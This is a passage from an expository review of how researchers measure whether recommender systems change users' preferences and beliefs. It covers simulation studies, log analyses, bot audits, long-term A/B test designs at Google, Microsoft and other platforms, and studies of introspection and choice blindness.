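| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 | 1.54 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would on balance have disliked if their preferences had developed naturally. The penalty cut engagement by about 30% and removed most of the shift in preferences.

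Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the learned model ranked the recommenders correctly. Its estimates of the size of the shift were much worse. For the most manipulative recommender, it recovered only about 40% of the true distance. It also estimated that users with natural preferences would have liked that recommender's items (2.05), but they would actually have disliked them (−1.09). A platform could use such a model to choose between two recommenders, but it shouldn't rely on it to certify that either has a small effect.

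### When the assumptions fail

Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with wrong values of β in the choice model. With moderate errors in β, the estimated preferences were still nearly as accurate as those from an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. Larger errors worsened both the estimates and the network's predictions of users' choices, so the researchers suggest comparing candidate choice models by how well they predict those choices.

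This check can't detect every error because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, different preferences can imply exactly the same choices. In their simulation, the network still recovered roughly the right preferences, which they credit to the restricted form of its output. Nobody could tell whether the preferences it inferred for real users were right.

An error in the choice model matters less for detecting change if it stays constant. Suppose an analyst assumes that β is 1 when it is really 2. Every preference will look twice as strong as it is, but a user who hasn't changed will still appear unchanged. If the platform then introduces autoplay and β falls to 1, the analyst will conclude that the user's preferences have halved in strength.

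The method can also fail when the new recommender differs a lot from past ones. If a platform has never shown anyone fifty videos in a row on one subject, its logs contain no direct evidence of how that affects people. The network will still produce a prediction by extrapolating from milder cases.

Carroll and colleagues report that their model correctly predicted natural shifts even though no user in the training data had interacted with the purely random recommender. This was a fairly easy test because half of the training histories came from a recommender that showed the random baseline's slate 80% of the time, so about 40% of all slates in the data matched the baseline's. The long-horizon recommender was probably further from the training data, which may be why the model underestimated its effect so badly, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

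Predicting forward from today's users can also miss part of the induced shift, because past recommenders may already have changed them. To estimate the whole shift, researchers need to know what people would be like if they had used a different recommender from the start. Carroll and colleagues try to estimate this by inferring each user's initial preferences from their later choices, then simulating forward under the alternative recommender. This was somewhat less accurate than predicting forward from current users. Real people would be harder still to model because their preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and the researchers expect that capturing those beliefs would take much more data, of more varied kinds.

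### Studies of real logs

*Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) also starts from an estimate of what users initially wanted, but it compares existing recommendation algorithms and uses both real-world and synthetic datasets. Its benchmark has four stages: calculate initial preferences, collect training data, train each algorithm and let it interact with users, and compute two metrics, a Manipulation Score and a Preference Shift.

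The benchmark is meant to distinguish two reasons why a new algorithm may get more clicks: it may be better at finding what people want, or better at getting them to choose things they didn't want. In the tests, algorithms with high click rates were not necessarily better at identifying users' initial preferences, and they led users to choose more items that they had not initially favoured. The training data strongly affected how manipulative the algorithms were, especially the more powerful ones.

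A stored dataset doesn't show how users would react to a newly trained algorithm, so even with real data a model has to simulate their reactions. The benchmark therefore compares modelled behaviour with estimated preferences. Users' choice of items they did not initially favour is also weak evidence of manipulation, because people make the same kind of choice when they discover something new that they like.

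#### MovieLens

*Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) is an early study of real users over time. It uses logs from MovieLens, a site run by the research group GroupLens, where people rate films and receive recommendations based on the ratings of users with similar tastes. The researchers examined whether the recommended films became less diverse as people kept rating, and whether following recommendations made the films people watched less diverse. They measured the diversity of a set of films from the tags that users had attached to them.

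Nguyen and colleagues found that the recommender exposed users to a slightly narrower set of films over time. Users who took the recommendations saw less narrowing than those who didn't, and gave films higher ratings. The "filter bubble" theory predicts the opposite, that personalisation traps people in ever more similar content.

The findings cover which films were recommended (exposure) and which were watched (behaviour), but they don't measure preferences separately. The comparison between the two groups is also open to selection bias, because users chose whether to take recommendations. Curious people may be more willing to try a suggested film and may already have broader tastes. Because both groups used MovieLens, comparing them doesn't show what people would have watched without a recommender. Some of the narrowing may also have happened because people ran out of well-known films they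 hadn't seen.

#### Amazon book ratings

MovieLens is a university project, so it has less commercial reason than a shop to make its users predictable. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) looks for signs of preference manipulation at Amazon, using about 51 million book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It tests whether it became harder over time for users to change their preferences, using Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury proposed in 2019.

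Barrier-to-Exit starts from a user's "revealed preference" for a category such as thrillers. For each period, Rystrøm multiplies each book's star rating by how well the book fits the category, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds up the results. Five stars for a pure thriller and four stars for a book that half fits would give 5 + 2 = 7. The upper and lower thresholds are the user's own recent average plus and minus two standard deviations. A user counts as having changed preference when their score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. The barrier is the sum of their scores in between, which is meant to capture how much they had to rate before the change registered.

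Barrier-to-Exit rose by about 1.8% a year, after controlling for how many ratings each user made during the change. This compounds to about 43% over 20 years. The standard error was 0.1 percentage points, so the trend is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is harder to tell whether the trend has anything to do with Amazon's recommender. The data don't include what Amazon recommended, or what people bought or browsed without leaving a rating. The study therefore measures trends in self-reports and infers preferences from them, but doesn't measure exposure to recommendations. Someone who slowly loses interest in thrillers for their own reasons will have a high barrier, as will someone who keeps returning to thrillers because of the recommender. Changes in who reviews books, or in what reviews are for, could also produce a trend. The study has no comparison group of readers who used a different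 recommender over the same years.

Under the formula, a one-star review of a thriller adds 1 to the user's score for thrillers, so a reader who hated three thrillers appears to prefer them more than a reader who rated none. The measure is also defined only for users who changed. If a recommender kept some users from ever leaving a category, they would drop out of the sample, which could lower the average barrier.

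Only about 50,000 of some 15 million users met the criteria, and they were unusually active reviewers. Rystrøm concludes that the study does not provide a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

### Audits with automated accounts

Researchers who lack exposure data can generate their own with sock-puppet audits, in which they create fake accounts and record what the platform recommends to those accounts. They have used these audits to investigate whether recommenders lead people towards extreme content.

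In a simple audit, the researcher sets up several new accounts, has a bot watch a different kind of video on each, and compares the recommendations. The accounts are otherwise identical, so differences in the recommendations come from the viewing history, apart from random variation in the system. The weakness of this design is that bots follow scripts. If a bot always clicks on the top recommendation, the audit shows where the recommender would lead a user who did that, but few people may behave that way.

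Ordinary activity logs mix the recommender's contribution with users' own choices, because real users search, subscribe and follow links from other sites. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this on YouTube with what they call counterfactual bots. The bots first replay a real person's viewing history, so that the platform treats them as that person. One bot then continues with what the person went on to watch, while others follow the recommendations according to a fixed rule. Comparing the first bot with the others separates the recommender's contribution from the person's own choices.

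Such a comparison isolates what the system recommends for a given history. It can't show a change in beliefs or preferences, because a bot has none. If the bots that follow recommendations end up with more moderate videos than the real person watched, the recommender was not steering the person towards more partisan ones at that point. But the person's taste for partisan videos may itself have come from recommendations they received years earlier, and the bots start from a history that already includes that influence.

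The causal framework of Sharma and colleagues sorts audits by what the auditor changes and what outcome they measure. In an audit with bots, the auditor changes the bots' behaviour and measures the recommendations. To find out whether a recommender changes people, researchers have to change the recommendations instead and measure the effect on people.

Audits of the recommender's response are still useful for studying users' control over their feeds. Sharma and colleagues define reachability as the highest probability a user could achieve, by changing their ratings, of receiving a particular item. Their version extends earlier one-step measures to several steps, during which the recommender keeps adapting. Barrier-to-Exit is an attempt to infer something similar from ratings alone. An auditor who can query the recommender can calculate reachability directly, without guessing why a particular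 user was slow to change.

### Checking observational estimates against an experiment

Researchers can test observational methods by applying them to a question that an experiment has already answered. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this with data from the internet radio service Pandora. The experiment varied the number of adverts rather than recommendations, but the comparison shows how well the usual statistical corrections work on a platform's logs.

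From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising and kept each person in the same group throughout. Nine groups covered every combination of 3, 4 or 6 breaks an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 adverts per break. A separate control group kept the standard schedule of 4 breaks an hour with an average of 1.5 adverts per break.

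The schedules ranged from 3 to 12 adverts an hour, but the group with the most adverts heard only a little over twice as many as the group with the fewest, because Pandora often had no suitable advert to play and the experiment covered only its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening. Goli and colleagues therefore used the random assignment as an instrument, relying only on the differences in advertising that it caused. If one group heard two more adverts an hour than another and listened 1% less, for example, the estimated effect would be 0.5% less listening for each extra advert an hour.

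More adverts made people listen less and more likely to buy an advert-free subscription. The effect on listening developed slowly. Over the full 21 months, listeners were three times as sensitive to adverts as a one-month experiment would have suggested, so a study based on a few weeks of logs might have badly underestimated the effect even without confounding.

The researchers then analysed the data as if there had been no experiment. They tried ordinary regression, methods that follow the same listeners over time, detailed controls for fixed differences, and instruments that didn't come from the random assignment. These methods were often biased. They considerably overstated how much adverts reduced listening, and they were inconclusive about whether people preferred a few long breaks or many short ones. They also wrongly suggested that more adverts would lead to fewer subscriptions.

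The way Pandora sells adverts suggests how this could happen. Advertisers limit how often one person hears the same advert in a day or week. Someone who listens all day may use up their available adverts, and Pandora then plays music in the empty slots. The keenest listeners would hear fewer adverts per hour. If they are also the most likely to subscribe, the logs will show low advertising alongside heavy listening and many subscriptions. This would exaggerate the apparent effect of adverts on listening and could reverse their apparent effect on subscriptions. Following the same person over time might not help, since people also use up their adverts faster in the weeks when they listen more.

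Recommendations are likely to be at least as hard to study in this way. Pandora's adverts depended partly on listeners' age, sex and location, whereas a recommender chooses items because it predicts that each user will respond to them. What people see is therefore related by design to what they would have done anyway.

People who work on these systems seem to agree. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants broadly expected predictions of long-term outcomes from short-term behaviour in ordinary logs to be biased, and they gave free time as an example of a hidden cause. People with more free time use a platform more this week and are also more likely to be using it months later, but a change that raises use this week won't necessarily keep anyone on the platform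 for longer. Some participants from media platforms doubted that this confounding could ever be eliminated.

Participants from two organisations nevertheless said that launch decisions based on these predictions usually agreed with those based on the long-term results. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this is an easier test than estimating an effect accurately. A platform deciding whether to launch a feature may only need to know whether its effect is positive or negative. Researchers who want to know how far a recommender has shifted its users also need the size of the effect. For Pandora's subscriptions, the observational methods got even the direction wrong.

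## Behavioural experiments that separate a changed user from a changed feed

Platforms routinely use A/B tests to evaluate changes to their services. The platform randomly assigns some users to version A and others to version B, then compares what the two groups do. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 of these tests a year, and some run over 100,000, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

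Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the version. But the groups are still seeing different feeds, and the difference may disappear once they see the same one.

### What an ordinary A/B test mixes together

Suppose after three months, users of recommender A click on 5.0% of the items they see and users of recommender B click on 6.0%. B may pick items that almost anyone would be more likely to click on. This immediate effect starts on the first day and ends when the platform switches B off. Three months of B may also have changed its users, so that they would now respond differently to any feed. The gap of 1 percentage point combines the immediate effect with this learned change, and the two may work in opposite directions.

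In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether the adverts people saw on Google's search page in one month affected their willingness to click on adverts later. They explain in a summary of the work, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, that these learned changes are often much smaller than immediate effects. Immediate effects also drift with the seasons and with unrelated updates to the system, and even a small drift can hide a learned change. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for this drift with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

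### Giving both groups the same feed

The simpler of Google's two designs adds a post-period after the A/B test, when everyone gets A and the researchers keep comparing the original groups. Any difference that remains must then come from the versions the groups had during the test. The researchers also compare the groups before the test to check that they were alike.

A post-period gives no results until the test is over, which can take months. Google's other design measures the learned change during the test. Each day, the platform gives B to a fresh random sample from a large pool of users, for that day only. These users have A on almost all other days. The researchers compare them with users who have had B throughout the test. Both groups have B on the day of the comparison, and they differ only in what they had before.

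In the example, suppose that former B users click on 4.8% of items once everyone gets A, and that users new to B click on 6.2%.

| Version users had before | Click rate with A now | Click rate with B now |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| B | 4.8% | 6.0% |

In the post-period, the difference between the two figures for A is 4.8 − 5.0 = −0.2 percentage points. In the daily comparison, the difference between the two figures for B is also −0.2 (6.0 − 6.2). The ordinary A/B test compares 6.0 with 5.0, and the difference of +1.0 combines an immediate effect of +1.2 with a learned change of −0.2. B gets more clicks even though it has made its users slightly less willing to click.

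The two designs can give different results. If B adds a banner that A lacks, and users learn to ignore it, the daily comparison will detect the change but the post-period won't, because A has no banner to ignore. A learned change may also fade as people get used to A again, so the post-period result depends on how soon researchers measure behaviour after users return to A.

Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Someone who deletes their cookies may end up in the other group, which biases the estimate. Researchers can reduce the problem by analysing only the cookies they assigned at the start.

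### What Google found about adverts

The long-term experiments changed how many adverts people saw and how the system ranked them, usually for about three months. In ten of these experiments, users' willingness to click on adverts moved gradually towards a new level. The path roughly followed an exponential curve,

learned change after t days = L(1 − e^(−λt)),

where L is the final change and λ is the learning rate, which was about the same in all ten. A common learning rate makes forecasting easier. If half of the final change takes 30 days, a change of −0.1 percentage points on day 30 implies about −0.2 in the end.

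Hohnhold and colleagues found that seeing poor adverts made people less likely to click on later ones, while seeing good adverts made them more likely to click. They call these effects ads blindness and ads sightedness. They measured an advert's quality by its relevance and the quality of the page it linked to.

Learned changes were strong on smartphones, and these findings led Google to cut the number of adverts in its mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. A short test might well have supported showing more adverts.

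The dependence on advert quality suggests that people's beliefs had changed, since repetition alone should have had similar effects for good and bad adverts. In the choice model, poor adverts would lower *p*, the user's estimate of the chance that an item is good. However, the experiments recorded only behaviour. People may have stopped looking at the part of the page where adverts appear, without forming any view about them. That would lower *a*, the effect of presentation, and would also reduce the click rate.

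### When the same algorithm shows different items

Search adverts depend heavily on what a person has just typed, so two groups who make similar searches should see similar adverts in a post-period. A personalised feed depends much more on the person's past. When B ends and everyone gets A, the recommender still has three months of clicks that some users made under B, so the groups see different items even though they have the same algorithm.

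Suppose everyone clicks on 10% of football clips and 5% of other clips, and nobody's tastes have changed. B showed a lot of football, so its users have more football in their histories. In the post-period, A shows former B users 30 football clips in every 100, and the other group 20. Former B users therefore click on 6.5% of their clips, and the others on 6.0%. A researcher who relied on the post-period would wrongly report a learned change of half a percentage point.

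The daily comparison has the same weakness, because users who get B for one day bring histories they built up under A. The accounts they follow also carry over. On X, for instance, people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept following accounts that the algorithmic feed had led them to.

#### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A difference that outlasts the treatment can be hard to interpret, as an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The analysis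 follows 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups.

During the campaign, 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group had a reminder in their feed. The treatment group used the app 14.75% more at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, long after the boost had ended.

Among people who received a reminder (a clip of under thirty seconds) only because of the boost, night use rose by an estimated 93%. This percentage is probably too high, because it divides these people's increase by the average night use of the whole sample, a third of whom never opened the app at night that week.

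The weeks after the campaign work like a post-period, so by Google's reasoning the reminders must have changed the users. Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders mainly changed the recommender. In their account, the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and the reminders produced new data that led it to adjust those people's feeds.

What the feeds contained supports this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's, and books a 2.4% smaller share. The categories that gained most tended to be those already common in celebrity fans' feeds. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not affect, stayed the same, which makes it less likely that people had simply become more attached to the app.

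People also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had got better at choosing videos within each category. But the same pattern would appear if people had become keener to watch, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out.

The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, much less than the share of games, which is odd if the system had learned that people wanted celebrities. The recommender also takes the time of day into account, so if the campaign got people into the habit of watching later at night, their feeds might have shifted towards whatever does well at those hours. Luo and colleagues reject habit as the main explanation because they would expect it to repeat people's old viewing patterns, but a new habit of staying up wouldn't have to do that. They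 also inferred the recommender's update from the feeds, without observing its internal estimates of what users like.

The recommender learns from everyone's behaviour, so the treatment group's clicks may also have changed the control group's feeds. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds.

#### Fixed items and reset histories

Researchers can remove the effect of personalised histories by showing both groups the same items. They might insert the same randomly chosen videos into a few slots in everyone's feed and compare clicks on those videos only. In the football example, both groups would click on the same share of the test videos, and the false learned change would disappear.

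This makes the feed slightly worse for everyone in the experiment, because the recommender would not have picked the test items for them. Each group would also need to see test items about 180,000 times to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 5.0% and 4.8%, even if every click were independent of the others. A large platform could manage that in a day with one slot per user, but a university team with a thousand volunteers would struggle.

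The rest of the feed can still affect whether people click on an item. A mediocre cooking video may get more clicks among dull videos than among excellent ones. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the whole page the same, but then people may leave because nothing on it interests them.

Alternatively, the platform can reset the histories. It would save each user's profile before the experiment, restore it afterwards, and make the recommender ignore everything the user did in between. Recommendations would get worse for a while, and users might notice. Resetting is more intrusive when people have followed new accounts, since the platform would have to undo choices they made deliberately.

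A reset must also cover the parts of the recommender that all users share, because these have learned from clicks made under B. A platform could train a separate recommender on each group's data from the start. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this separation may make the experiment differ from what happens after launch, when the system learns from everyone's data.

#### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

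*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which Spotify recommended podcasts to two randomly assigned groups. One group saw recommendations personalised using their music listening, while the other saw podcasts popular among people of similar demographics.

Personalisation increased the number of podcast streams by about 29%. It reduced the diversity of what the average person listened to by about 12%, but increased the diversity of podcasts across all listeners by about 6%, as listeners differed more from each other.

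Most of this could be an immediate effect, since people given a narrower choice tend to listen more narrowly. But listening also changed in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered, which is more relevant to whether the users themselves changed. The recommendations seem to have affected what people chose for themselves. People may have acquired a taste for the subject, or they may have gone back to a show they had started. Researchers could distinguish these by checking whether people also sought out new shows on the same subject.

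### Effects that wear off

People often respond to a change because it is new. This is called a novelty effect, and it fades as they get used to the change. A primacy effect is the reverse, in which people use a feature more as they learn how it works. Both are learned changes, and Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, developed a way to estimate them from an ordinary A/B test at Microsoft. It applies difference-in-differences to the two groups:

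learned change = (B later − B at first) − (A later − A at first).

Suppose B users click 6.2% of the time in the first week and 6.3% in the last, while A users go from 5.0% to 5.3% because Christmas is approaching. The learned change is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 percentage points, as before. If B's items suit the holidays better than A's, the estimate will be wrong. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large errors of this kind rare, and suggest running the test for longer or repeating it at another time of year.

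Personalisation can also distort the result, because a new recommender collects data about its users during the test and its choices may improve. If they do, clicks will rise in group B even if no user has learned anything, and the formula will count the rise as a change in the users.

A Microsoft test shows what a novelty effect can look like. The company replaced an Outlook.com button on the msn.com home page with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on the button, 27% on the button next to it, and 4.7% on the whole page. The increase on the Mail button shrank rapidly from day to day, and the method detected a significant decline in the effect on total clicks (p = 0.008). Sadeghi and colleagues think that people had clicked repeatedly because they expected their email to open as usual, and stopped once they learned what the new button did. An analyst who looked only at totals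 for the whole test might have concluded that people liked the button. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying users.

#### Which estimate is more precise

Google's approach is safer when the season affects the two versions differently, because it compares people who have the same version on the same day. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that Microsoft's approach is more precise. In their description of Google's approach, k equal groups switch from A to B one after another. With n users in total, its estimate of the learned change has variance 2kσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of users' behaviour in one period. The variance of Microsoft's estimate is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between the same person's behaviour in two periods. For a week of daily estimates with ρ = 0.5, Google's approach needs eight groups and has a variance of 16σ²/n, compared with 4σ²/n for Microsoft's.

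Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, got the opposite ranking. They added artificial effects to the click records of 41,768 users and had those users join the test at different times. The average 95% confidence interval was 1.08 wide with Microsoft's method and 0.76 with Google's. As they applied it, Microsoft's method uses only people who were in the test from the start, which wastes data when many join later. Their own method pools the estimates from everyone who joined and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Its intervals were 0.38 wide.

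They also simulated a streaming service that shows adverts between streams. The adverts drove people away, and the total number of clicks over users' remaining time on the service fell. But the long-term effect looked harmless when measured by advert clicks per active user, which rose at first and then returned almost to normal. A post-period also misses this loss of users, because it includes only people who still use the service. If B drove some users away, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

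### How long platforms run their tests

A learned change can take months to develop, but most tests are much shorter. Workshop participants told Sigerson and colleagues that tests typically last between three days and three months. Sigerson and colleagues also cite a survey of 13 organisations, which found that most experiments last two weeks or less. But at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more.

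Longer tests often lead to the same decision as shorter ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Workshop participants thought that effects seldom change direction over time, and that published work exaggerates how often they do because reversals make better stories.

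However, an effect can shrink or grow a great deal without changing the decision. When Pinterest tested badges, its number of daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. The Pandora advertising experiment showed that two months may also be too short.

Participants reported that a change in social media ranking takes around a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, it reaches about 29% of its final size after two weeks.

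Sigerson and colleagues also collected cases in which the direction did reverse.

| Platform and change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer checks on quality, such as those against clickbait | After a month, activity was higher on most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | After two years, activity was lower |
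| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

In all three cases, higher quality reduced activity on the platform at first but increased it later. Users may have learned what to expect, as they did with Google's adverts. People have a reason to open a notification if earlier ones were usually worth reading.

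Search engines show a similar pattern. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out that worse results make people search more in the short term, because they have to try again, but also make them more likely to give up on the service. When Bing deliberately made its results worse, its researchers concluded that users gradually lost confidence in it and came back less often.

However, these tests compared groups that were still using different versions, so they don't isolate a change in the users. The recommender may have learned more about some users than others, and some users may have left. A reversal is a good reason to add a post-period, but it can't replace one.

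### Words in posts as a measure of mood

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) used the words people wrote, rather than their clicks, to detect changes in them. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users. It hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group, and some containing negative words from another. Control groups had a similar number of posts hidden at random, so that the researchers could separate the effect of emotional content from the effect of seeing fewer posts.

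Software then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to roughly the 51st percentile.

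The experiment is good evidence that the feed affected what people wrote. Kramer and colleagues interpreted this as emotional contagion, meaning that people took on the mood of the posts they read. Their interpretation also assumes that the words in a post reveal the writer's mood, and random assignment does not support that assumption.

People may copy the words they have just read without feeling any different. They may also hold back a cheerful holiday photo out of tact when their friends all seem to be having a bad week, even if they feel as cheerful as before. A word counter can also misread posts, since "not happy" contains a positive word. These misreadings would mostly add noise if they were equally common in all groups, but copying and tact depend on the feed, so they could produce the same result as a change in mood.

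Conversely, a person could feel worse after reading about other people's successes and still post something upbeat. The tiny effects on words therefore don't show that the effects on mood were equally tiny. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask some users how they felt and check whether their answers changed along with the words they posted.

The study also measured people's posts only while their feeds were different, so it can't show whether even the change in wording lasted.

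### Belief, habit and familiarity

Suppose researchers deal with all these problems by resetting the histories, showing both groups the same videos and tracking who left. If former B users still click on more cycling videos than former A users, something about these people has changed, but it may not be how much they value cycling.

They may have come to believe that cycling videos are usually good. They may open the cycling page out of habit. They may also recognise certain presenters, and people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Familiarity can also affect what people watch without making them like it more, because they can only search for channels they have heard of. Each explanation predicts different behaviour in a further test.

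| What has changed | When the difference between the groups should shrink |
|---|---|
| Belief about the videos | When everyone gets trustworthy information about how good each video is |
| Habit | When the platform moves the cycling page or redesigns the app |
| Familiarity | When the videos come from channels that neither group has seen |
| Preference for cycling | In none of these tests |

The predictions can fail, because reviews will not change the mind of someone who distrusts them, and a belief about cycling videos in general would also apply to new channels. Several of the changes may also have happened at once. Still, if the difference remains in all three tests, a changed preference becomes much more plausible.

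The beliefs these experiments plausibly changed are mostly about the service itself, such as whether its adverts are worth clicking or what a button does. People act on these beliefs whenever they use the service, so their clicks are evidence of them. Beliefs about the wider world are much harder to detect from clicks, because someone who has come to think that crime is rising may keep clicking on the same videos.

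## What survey answers can show about a changed belief

Researchers who want to know whether a feed has changed what people believe about the wider world usually have to ask them. They can ask "Is crime rising?" and compare the answers of people with different feeds. They can also ask users whether the app has changed their view of crime. Users will find the second question much harder, because they need to know what they would have believed with a different feed.

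### Asking people whether they have changed

Pollsters often ask people directly whether something changed their views. Almost a quarter of US social media users said that social media had led them to change their views on an issue, according to Pew Research Center's *23% of users in U.S. say social media led them to change* (2020). This figure leaves out anyone who changed without noticing, and it includes anyone who credits social media with a change they would have made without it.

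Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that asking people whether new information changed their attitudes exaggerates how much it did. One of their examples is a 2017 poll that asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Of these voters, 29% said "more likely", probably meaning that they supported Moore anyway. Graham and Coppock call it response substitution when people use a question about change to state their current opinion. When they let some randomly chosen respondents state that opinion first, the exaggeration shrank substantially.

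Users' answers about how a recommender has changed them may depend on whether they like it. Someone who likes TikTok may say that it has broadened their mind, and someone who dislikes it may say that it has made them angrier, whatever it actually did.

Graham and Coppock propose asking people for two opinions instead of asking how their opinion changed. In 2019 they asked about 4,000 Americans to rate their support for impeaching Donald Trump from 1 to 7, and then asked how they would have answered if they had not known that Trump withheld military aid to Ukraine while urging its president to investigate the Biden family. Most people (72%) gave the same answer twice, and the average difference was 0.16 points. In tests against randomised experiments, this format was consistently more accurate than asking about change. A later correction notice, *Errata*, adds that answers to questions about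 change give the wrong direction for an effect far more often.

People's guesses about what they would have thought can still be mistaken, so Graham and Coppock treat the answers as beliefs about causes. Guessing is probably harder for a feed than for a single news story, because users would have to imagine months of posts they never saw.

### Why people may not know what influenced them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people pick a cause that seems plausible.

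In a well-known study, researchers laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Recommenders also put items in order, so users may click on a video because it is at the top and later say they chose it for its subject.

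People can also report an influence that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

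Another experiment tested where such explanations come from. Participants read a portfolio about a woman and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied which facts about her each person saw, so they could calculate how much each fact affected the judgments. Participants then reported how much they thought each fact had affected them. Observers who had not read the portfolio guessed how such facts would affect someone.

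| Judgment | Correlation between participants' reports and the true effects | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Participants were right about intelligence, where common sense is a good guide, but so were the observers, who had not made the judgments themselves. For the other three judgments, participants' reports closely matched the observers' guesses and had little to do with the true effects. Users who have read that YouTube radicalises people might similarly report that it radicalised them. To check, researchers could ask people who have never used YouTube what it would do to a typical user. Users' reports are evidence of self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than these guesses.

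People may not notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman on busing, the policy of transporting pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration. High school students first gave their opinions in a questionnaire. One or two weeks later, they discussed busing in groups with a student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against their view. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. On average, these students then recalled having opposed it all along, although the researchers had reminded them that their recollections would be checked against their original answers. No one said that the discussion had changed their position.

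Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. The effect of position also appears only when researchers compare many shoppers, so no single shopper could have observed it. Likewise, no single user could observe a small average effect of a feed.

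### Failing to recognise one's own answers

Experiments on "choice blindness" test whether people notice when someone alters a choice they have just made. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people at Lund University to rate 12 political statements on a tablet. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer, but they corrected only half of the altered ones.

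When participants rated the same statements again a week later, their attitudes had moved towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given reasons for "their" answers. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these results.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used sleight of hand to change people's answers on paper questionnaires shortly before the 2010 Swedish election. They altered an average of 6.8 out of 12 answers for the 113 people in the manipulated group. These participants corrected 22% of the altered answers that they discussed, and 92% accepted an overall score at odds with their original position. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points towards the altered score on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points towards the true score in a control group.

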